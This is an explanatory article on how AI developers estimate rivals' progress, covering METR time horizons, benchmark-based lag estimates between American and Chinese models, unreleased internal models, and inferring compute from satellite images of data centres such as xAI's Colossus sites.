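# How AI developers gauge rival progress and misjudge it

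## What does it mean for one AI developer to be ahead of another?

Companies that build advanced AI decide how fast to move partly by guessing how far their rivals have got. They base these guesses on the models rivals sell, scores in standard tests, the size of data centres, leaks, hires and rumour. Some of the guesses have been badly wrong. The best-known precedent is what historians call the missile gap, a Cold War episode between 1957 and 1961 in which many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, far more long-range missiles than the United States.

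Judging such guesses requires some idea of what "ahead" means, and in AI the word has several meanings.

### The developers and their models

A frontier developer is a company whose best AI models are among the most capable in the world. At the end of 2026, two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have the strongest claim to the top. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research institute Epoch AI builds this index from many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks on which models are scored. Google, with its Gemini 4 models, belongs in the same group. Meta and Elon Musk's AI company made up ground during the summer, but John Belton, a portfolio manager interviewed by the news outlet Axios for *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*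 (2026), did not think they had caught up. The Chinese start-up Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. In July, the Axios column *Behind the Curtain* (2026) placed it in the same tier as the most expensive American models.

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. To train it, a developer adjusts those numbers, first on enormous quantities of text and other data and then, usually, through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for passing tests. Training a frontier model can take months. The result is an internal model, which the company's staff may already be using but which is not available to anyone outside. It becomes a released model when the company sells access to it or publishes the parameters, and rivals can then test it too. A company can also withhold a model, permanently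 or until it finishes its safety work, or give access to only a few chosen customers.

### Four things to estimate

A developer assessing a rival may want to know what the rival's best models can do today, how fast that ability is growing, what resources the rival has, or what it intends to do. Resources include money, data and researchers, but above all compute, the computing power that trains and runs models. Intentions include whether the rival will release its next model, whether it will use its compute for training or for serving customers, and whether it would slow down if others did.

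The evidence is much better for some of these than for others. Anyone can try out a released model, but METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do, needs at least one to two weeks to run a model through its tasks, and it skips some models for lack of capacity. Judging a developer's speed takes at least two measurements some months apart. Data centres and chips leave physical traces, but intentions leave very few, so people tend to rely on assumptions about them. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause in American AI development "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He stated this as a fact, but it is a forecast of what several companies and a government would choose in a situation that has not arisen.

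Many statements about rivals mix the four. Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai, predicted in the summer that China would have a "Fable-class" model before the first quarter of 2027. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so Tang was forecasting a lag of less than seven months. His forecast depended on where Chinese models stood at the time and how fast they would improve.

### Months and ability

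Tang's forecast measures the lag between developers in time. By this measure, a developer is six months ahead if its rival's best model today matches the best model the developer had six months ago. The alternative is to compare the two companies' models at the same moment and say how much better one is. This requires a unit of ability, and the most widely used is the time horizon.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives an AI agent six attempts at each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people took. The time horizon is the task length, in skilled-human working time, at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance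 of success. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

Time horizons have grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (January 2026) estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months since 2023. The latest estimate, from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, is about 3.6 months.

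With a doubling time, one can turn months into ability. If horizons double every *d* months, a lag of *L* months corresponds to a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

If the length of task that models can handle doubles every seven months, a developer with a six-month lead has a model that can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival's can (2^(6/7)). At the November 2026 pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the same lead means tasks about 3.2 times as long (2^(6/3.6)).

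| Lag | Horizons double every 7 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.6 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 6.9 times | 10.1 times |

A lead of the same number of months can therefore be a larger advantage than it used to be. A developer once took almost a year to build a 3.2-fold advantage, and now takes six months.

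The formula assumes that both companies improve at the same rate. Suppose instead that the leader's horizon doubles every 3.6 months, while a rival six months behind doubles its own every three months. The rival would take 30 months to catch up. A modest difference in speed matters little over one product cycle but a great deal over several years, so a developer may care more about how fast a rival is improving than about its latest model.

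The conversion is uncertain because single measurements are noisy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR cites an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, which amounts to over a year of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months. METR had too few long tasks to tell the strongest models apart. In its November update, it used new, harder tasks and found horizons of up to 27 hours.

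Some of this error shifts all models' results the same way, so it does little harm to a comparison of two developers' models on the same tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

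However, increasing a time horizon by the same factor does not always represent the same gain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, equal factors correspond to roughly equal gains, so the formula suits today's best models, whose horizons run to many hours. It is less suitable for comparing today's leads with those from the years when horizons were only minutes long.

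Ramez Naam, a technology writer, disputes the figures on broader grounds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He uses data that OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their own research work. At an 80% success rate, he calculates, the horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The inferred horizons come from Epoch's index, not METR's direct measurements, which weakens the comparison. The gap would matter little here, since it would shrink both rivals' horizons alike. More important, Naam finds that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that holds generally, a six-month lag amounts to less than a factor of 3.2 in the work these companies care about most.

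METR acknowledges part of this. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria that a computer can check, and agents did worse on messier ones. In other fields it found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. Hong also tried six models, including the two that top the index, on real work tasks from Epoch, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. The factor of 3.2 is best understood as applying to well-specified software tasks, and a developer that leads on those may trail elsewhere.

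### Internal and released models

METR's public chart covers public models. A rival's internal models may be better, and the first substantial evidence of how much better emerged in 2026.

The most systematic evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary of the report, METR found none of them significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May. At the latest pace, horizons would grow by about half in the two months between the end of the assessment and 19 May, so a model that was well ahead in March could look ordinary by then. Publicly documented models can also include unreleased ones. METR added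 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart in May, although Anthropic was keeping the model from the general public in April. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) was referring to it that month when it described a model so powerful that its maker would not release it.

By the autumn the gap appeared to have widened. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Five days later, Axios reported, the company announced a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. The proof came from a stronger model that OpenAI had not released. So OpenAI had a better model than Astra within a week of Astra's launch, and presumably had one for some time before it.

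Then, on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates had described unreleased models at both as far more powerful than anything on sale. Mills gives no measurement, and many of the sources were worried about safety, which may have affected their choice of words. Still, the models' mathematical results make the description hard to dismiss. An unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other problems. These results are all in one field and can't be converted into a lead in months.

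An attempt at such a number exists for Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) charts Anthropic's models, some of them internal, on a scale of general capability. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) noticed that two internal models were only 1.6 to 1.7 points away from public models of the same date. Scores were rising by 29 points a year, so the gap was about three weeks of progress. This is one reader's inference, and dprkay took each pair to be versions of the same underlying model, which one would expect to be close. We can infer little from it about the strongest model Anthropic had.

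METR could not settle the question in public because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain how to weigh it. A rival trying to estimate Anthropic's speed from outside has far less evidence than METR had.

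The gap may also change with company policy. Mills reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did that, rivals would learn less and less from their released models.

### Overestimates and underestimates

A developer overestimates a rival when it judges the rival to be further along than it turns out to be, and underestimates it when it judges the rival to be less far along. Unreleased models can cause either mistake. If two companies are exactly level and each keeps a new model in-house for two months before releasing it, each knows its own internal model but sees only the other's released one. A company that compares the two directly will conclude that it is two months ahead, or about 1.5 times ahead in time horizon at the current pace, so both companies will underestimate each other. A company that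 knows its rivals hold models back can instead overestimate them by assuming they have unreleased models that don't exist. A company can also overestimate a rival's resources while underestimating its ability, so it helps to say which of the four things an estimate is about.

A company's estimate of a rival's progress can affect how much testing it does before a release. An extra month of tests would seem to use up the company's whole lead if the rival appears to be one month behind, but only a small part of it if the rival appears to be a year behind. A company that overestimates the rival's progress may skip tests that it had time for, while one that underestimates it may count on months that it does not have.

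## What do released models and benchmark scores show about a rival?

Anyone can test a released model, but most people look up benchmark scores instead. Buyers, officials and journalists use public leaderboards to form a shared view of who leads, according to the State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, so one new score can change many minds at once. In 2026, estimates based on these scores differed widely on how far Chinese developers were behind American ones.

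### Turning scores into months

One way to measure a rival's lag on a benchmark is to count the months between when the leader first reached the rival's best score and when the rival did. Suppose the leader scored 80% in February, 90% in May and 92% in November, and the rival scores 90% in November. The rival is two percentage points behind, but it is also six months behind, because the leader reached 90% in May. A news report could accurately give either figure.

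Most scores do not match so neatly. If the rival had scored 86%, its lag would be between six and nine months, because the leader was below that score in February and above it by May. A straight line between the leader's two results gives about seven months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), estimates a range in the same way for Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced on 16 July. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, K3 falls between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex (released 5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (released 5 March), so its lag is 4.4 to 5.3 months.

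This lag is backward-looking, but a developer deciding how long it can spend on safety tests needs a forecast of how long the rival will take to reach the leader's present level. By extending the trend in Chinese models' scores, scaling01 estimated that these models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. Mythos Preview did not affect K3's backward-looking lag, because K3 was far from matching it. A leader can therefore jump far ahead without changing the lag that most people quote.

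### Nearly level, or eight months behind

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in April. It used nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, it borrowed a method from exam design called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of answering correctly is

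1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. CAISI estimated these abilities using 35 models and 16 benchmarks, giving each of the five fields equal weight, and plotted the best American and Chinese models over time. V4 Pro matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, had roughly 12 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

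The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". Its main figure, an American lead of 2.7%, comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings. In March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

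The 2.7% is the 39-point difference as a share of the rating, not a difference in test scores. It means little because the zero of a chess-style scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the lead to 1.6% without changing any votes. The difference in points is more useful because, under the usual chess formula, 39 points means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

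The two organisations looked at different Chinese models a month or so apart, but their results disagree mainly because they measured different things. Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, and any good model can answer many ordinary ones well. CAISI also found almost no difference on some of its tests, but a very large one on others.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
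| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% (estimated from part of the test) |

For a developer worried about a rival's engineering or hacking ability, the bottom half of the table is the more informative.

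Even when the gap is measured in months, the estimate depends on the index used. Using a popular index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* found DeepSeek V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind. The same method gave 3.4 months for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that model similar to a GPT model that OpenAI had released six months earlier.

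| Chinese model | Lag on the Artificial Analysis index | Lag on another measure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months | about 8 months (US government tests) |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | about 6 months (US government tests) |
| Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months (Epoch Capabilities Index) |

According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, so it is a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability. The Artificial Analysis and Epoch indexes differ even more in their forecasts than in the lags they show between Chinese and American models. If the trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch's.

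### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI's index covers a wider range of tests, but the lag it shows also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones (models available only through their developers) by an average of four months since January. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The estimate counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score strictly higher, the lag rose to six months.

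The average difference in ability was 8 index points. Epoch AI has found that the frontier advances by about 14 points a year, so 8 points amounts to nearly seven months. Epoch also likens those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same scores thus support estimates of the lag ranging from four months to more than eight, so CAISI's estimate of eight months no longer looks like an outlier.

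Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open or closed, lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Its latest figures, in *Open-weight models*, are for single fields. In October 2026 the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In September open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, had earlier put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

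News reports often give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap had fallen from 9% in May to 6% in June. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) was reporting a gap of around 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure could be accurate and still be compatible with the lag of six to seven months that Epoch found in cybersecurity that same month, just as two points and six months were in the invented example.

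### Why old tests stop working

A test also becomes less useful as scores approach the top of the scale. In the example, the leader gained ten points between February and May but only two in the next six months. When scores rise this slowly, a small error in the rival's score can change the estimated lag a lot. If the rival had scored 91% instead of 90%, a straight line between the leader's May and November results would give a lag of three months, not six. One of CAISI's mathematics tests has 30 problems, so each problem is worth more than three points.

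A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. Stanford HAI reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% to nearly 100% in a year. On a saturated test, a rival appears to have caught up only because the leader can't score much higher.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) build their comparison around this problem in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis. They argue that every benchmark belongs to an era. A test is designed to tell the models of the day apart, developers improve their scores until it no longer does, and then everyone moves on to another. A single set of tests therefore cannot track the gap from 2022 to 2026, so they divide the period into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and give each its own tests. Those for the first era included GSM8K, a set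 of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, which asks for short pieces of code.

SemiAnalysis finds a cycle within each era, in which a frontier developer makes an advance and others then work out what it did and close the gap. In each new era, open-weight models have taken half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model. This is a real change, but by the time they match that model, the leaders may have released several better ones. SemiAnalysis also says it chose its tests partly by "personal taste", and it kept some with known faults because it had no good substitute.

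Other measurements disagree on whether the gap is narrowing. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks and about 110 data points. For each benchmark, it measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score, such as 50%, and an open-weight model doing so. By that measure, the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. But yaroslavvb finds that it peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and has since shrunk to between two and three and a half months. DeepSeek's R1 model, released between those two dates, cut the lag sharply. The choice of tests probably accounts for much of the remaining disagreement.

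### Contaminated tests and tuned models

If test questions are in a model's training data, the model may score well by remembering the answers. This is called contamination, and one way to look for it is to compare results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions are harder to obtain. The LessWrong post finds open-weight models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. GLM-5.2 scored 75% to GPT-5.5's 81% on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, but 42% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published.

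Besides contamination, there are other possible reasons. Developers can train on tasks that resemble the popular tests without seeing the questions, and PortBench may be harder in ways that favour American models. People who run private tests also often use outside hosting companies, whose versions of open-weight models sometimes perform worse than they should. CAISI, however, ran the models on its own servers and still found a large difference. The LessWrong post notes that OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which may have raised closed models' scores and made the gap look too wide.

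A company can also submit a version of its model that is tuned for a leaderboard. In 2025, critics accused Meta of using specially tuned variants of Llama 4 to climb the rankings on Arena, then called LMArena, and of possibly training on test questions. Stanford HAI notes that Meta disputed this. A rival that took the ranking at face value would have overestimated the model available to Meta's customers.

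Stanford HAI also cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who argue that Arena's rankings are less reliable when companies can test model variants privately. Suppose a company privately submits ten equally good versions of a model, and chance typically moves each rating by 10 points in either direction. If the company publishes only the best result, that rating will on average be about 15 points too high. In March 2026, only 22 points separated the top four companies on Arena.

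### Who chose the tests

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, it published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had also beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's test of front-end coding.

scaling01 went through Moonshot's list and found 12 tests of vision and 12 of agent tasks, but none in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and no serious test of mathematics. On FrontierMath, which was not on the list, K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model. A week after the launch came UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. In another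 test, those models gained full control of the target program in 20 of 41 cases on average, and K3 in none.

In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted his estimate with K3's launch ten weeks later as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink. But K3's best results were in other fields, and it was still well behind in cyber capabilities.

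Other developers also reported better results for their models than CAISI did. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's put it level with one about eight months old. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

CAISI is not neutral either, since it belongs to one of the two governments in the contest. It chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, so it could not have picked them to fit the scores. However, it wrote two of the three tests on which V4 Pro fell furthest behind GPT-5.5, and outsiders cannot inspect PortBench. Keeping a test secret protects it from contamination but makes it harder for anyone else to check.

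Even fairly chosen tests can give misleading scores, depending on how they are run. CAISI gave models its mathematics questions with a special prompt from Z.ai, and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without the prompt.

### Using a rival's product

A developer can run a rival's released model on its own unpublished tasks, which the rival cannot have trained on, and see where the model fails. If the model is open-weight, the developer can also examine its parameters. Anyone can see that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, while the sizes of the leading American models are largely guesswork. scaling01 estimated some of those sizes from a remark by the head of Cursor, a company that makes coding software.

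Developers also study rivals' products to copy them. In Cloutier and colleagues' account, the gap closes this way in each era, as other companies identify the key advances, reverse-engineer them and build them into their own models. One shortcut is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing such attempts to Chinese companies, though nobody outside those companies knows how much they help. A company that has learned mainly from a rival's outputs may match the rival's current model without being able to build the next one, so a rapid rise in its scores is weak evidence that it will overtake the rival.

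Testing a rival's product can also lead a company to underestimate that rival. When CAISI measured the cybersecurity ability of American models, it used versions with the developers' system-level safeguards switched off. The versions on sale have these safeguards on and refuse some requests, so a company testing them on hacking tasks may be refused on tasks that the models completed for CAISI.

### Scores date from release

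All these methods start the clock when a model becomes available to test. If the leader keeps a finished model in-house for *a* months and the rival keeps its equivalent for *b* months, then

measured lag = true lag + *b* − *a*

A leader that waits longer than its rival to release models will appear less far ahead than it is. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, but the company launched it only on 7 April, for selected customers. It released Fable 5, which has a similar estimated score, to the public on 9 June, three and a half months after staff had access to Mythos Preview. If a rival had released an equivalent model two weeks after finishing it, comparing public release dates would have made the rival's lag look three months shorter than it was.

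In March, Anthropic's best public model was Opus 4.6. On Epoch's index, it scores nearly six points below scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview, a gap of almost five months at the usual rate of progress. The estimate is rough, and the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's staff used in February may not have been the one launched in April. But a rival that accurately tested every model Anthropic sold in March could still have underestimated Anthropic's progress by several months.

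## What do data centres and chip purchases show about a rival?

In 2024, a propeller plane flew several times over a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, while its passengers photographed and filmed the building. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had recently turned the factory into Colossus, one of the world's largest data centres for training AI models. The passengers noted the gas turbines that xAI had trucked in to power the site and looked for clues about how it cooled its servers. The Information, a technology news outlet, learned of the flight from someone with direct knowledge of it and saw some of the photographs.

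The article identifies the passengers only as "employees of a data center competitor". In a newsletter on the same story, The Information lists the flight among the tactics of OpenAI and other AI developers trying to keep up with xAI. Both descriptions could be accurate, since developers rely on other companies to build and run many of their data centres. However, neither shows that anyone from OpenAI was on the plane.

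The speed of construction alarmed xAI's rivals. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. Its *S-1/A*, a filing that year for a sale of shares, reports that the first 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at Colossus were running within 122 days, and compares this with an industry norm of about two years for a new 100-megawatt (MW) data centre. The comparison overstates xAI's advantage, because xAI started with an existing building and the norm is for an empty site. Still, a rival that can build in months may train its next model much earlier than others expect. The newsletter reported growing concern that other companies' projects would miss their deadlines.

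Data centres also give earlier warning than benchmark scores, because outsiders can watch a building go up months before anyone trains a model in it.

### From cooling units to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outside the building, where a satellite or a plane can photograph it. An analyst can therefore count the cooling units, work out how much power the computers inside could use, and divide by the power that one chip needs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formulas behind its public database of data centres, which amount to:

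IT power = (number of cooling units × capacity of each) / cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power / (power of one chip × server and network overheads)

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment uses. The overheads allow for heat from other sources, such as lighting, and for the processors, memory and network equipment around each AI chip. Epoch estimates a cooling unit's capacity from its type, size and fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products.

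Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in the SemiAnalysis article *xAI's Colossus 2*, applied this reasoning to xAI's second Memphis data centre. They counted 119 chillers on the site on 22 August 2025 and estimated their cooling capacity at roughly 200 MW, or 1.7 MW per chiller. That was enough for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, at 1.8 kW each. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* records 121 chillers on 8 September and the same 200 MW.

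SpaceX later disclosed in its filing that the first group of chips at Colossus 2 consisted of about 110,000 GB200s drawing about 210 MW. The estimate was therefore within 5% on power and right on the number of chips. Musk had been posting about the site on X, so the estimate was not a blind test. Epoch converts the 110,000 chips into 278,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses different chips as a number of Nvidia H100s.

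### How far off the estimates can be

The same chiller can remove more or less heat depending on how its owner runs it, so Epoch's cooling model could in theory be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, but Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. With that margin, an estimate of 200 MW could mean a true value from 143 to 280 MW, or about 79,000 to 154,000 GB200 chips.

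Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause larger errors. Epoch once estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for the building's size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Some of Amazon's standard data centres hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking compute because they reveal little about the number or type of chips. Epoch usually infers the type from the owner's recent purchases, and its estimate of compute depends on that inference. At the first Colossus, each H100 needed about 1.3 kW, so 210 MW would have run about 160,000 of them. The same power would have run GB200s with the compute of 278,000 H100s, or 1.7 times as much. Strictly, a GB200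 contains two processors, but people in the industry usually count each processor as one GB200, so an analyst who took the term literally would double the estimate.

The power supply can mislead as well. Anyone who looked for turbines beside Colossus 2, as the passengers over Memphis did at the first site, would have found none. Scientific American reported that the main power station is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Aerial images can also reveal turbines that permits don't cover. xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines at the first Colossus, but an aerial survey in spring 2025 found 35, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

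That study also compared announcements by Khazna, a data centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, with images of its Ajman site. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the site's steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed that the foundations were still unfinished, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the end of the first phase to December 2026. A rival that relied on the press releases would have expected the chips more than a year too early.

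Combining several kinds of evidence works better than relying on one. For June 2026, Epoch calculated that Colossus 2 had enough cooling for about 850 MW of computing equipment and enough turbines for about 900 MW. SpaceX's filing had described an expansion that would bring the site's chips and servers to at least 830 MW. Epoch concluded from the images that the expansion had happened and got the number and type of chips from the filing, but most rivals do not publish such a filing.

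A good estimate of one site also doesn't give a developer's total. Epoch estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute at the start of December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Smaller data centres are easy to miss, and together they could hold a lot of chips.

Building speed is also hard to measure because it depends on the start date used. SpaceX counts 91 days for the first group of chips at Colossus 2. xAI bought the site on 7 March 2025, and Epoch's image from 8 September, six months later, shows turbines that were not yet fully connected. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count from the purchase and get six months for 200 MW of cooling, compared with 15 months for a project by OpenAI and its partners. xAI was fast by either measure, but a rival that relied on the 91-day figure would overestimate how quickly xAI could build from nothing.

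### Who uses the chips, and for what

The first Colossus had frightened xAI's rivals, but in May 2026 one of them, Anthropic, agreed to rent all its capacity, more than 300 MW and 220,000 chips. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Musk said he was willing to lease it because the company, by then called SpaceXAI, had already moved its training to Colossus 2. Epoch now lists Colossus 2 as a site that SpaceXAI owns but shares with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

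An analyst who credited the owner with all these chips would have overestimated SpaceXAI's compute and underestimated Anthropic's by the same amount. Photographs of a data centre don't show who is renting it. Tenants can also change quickly. Either side can end the SpaceX agreement on 90 days' notice, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race*. This deal was public, but Epoch notes that data centre arrangements are often secret.

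A developer also divides its compute between training new models, running experiments and serving customers. Anthropic said that the first Colossus would directly improve capacity for its subscribers. A rival that counted those 220,000 chips as training capacity would have overestimated the size of the model Anthropic could build with them.

Even chips that a company uses for training may deliver only a small share of their theoretical computing power, and satellite images can't show this. The Information reported that xAI had around 500,000 Nvidia chips but, according to an internal memo, was getting only about 11% of their theoretical computing power. A researcher at a rival told the outlet that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to exceed 40%, and called 11% "appallingly low". A competitor getting 40% could match xAI's useful output with about 140,000 of the same chips.

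SpaceX makes the same distinction in its filing, where it reports 1.0 GW of "nameplate" compute at the end of March 2026 and explains that this means installed capacity, not actual use. The two groups of chips it describes as online at Colossus 2 came to 430 MW, and the first Colossus had about 300 MW. The rest of the 1.0 GW may have been chips that were installed but not yet running.

### From compute to ability

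Even a developer that knew a rival's compute exactly would have to guess how good the resulting models would be. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI considers whether companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference by using theirs more efficiently, and identifies three ways to try.

Companies with less compute could invent better methods, but Epoch doubts that this favours them, because testing new ideas takes a lot of compute and the richest companies attract the best-paid researchers. Smaller companies could also copy the leaders' methods, as several developers did within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model. But the leaders can copy them too, and a company that learns a new method still needs months to train a model with it. Epoch thinks distillation helps the most. It guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute needed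 several-fold. It concludes that efficiency narrows a tenfold compute gap but probably does not close it.

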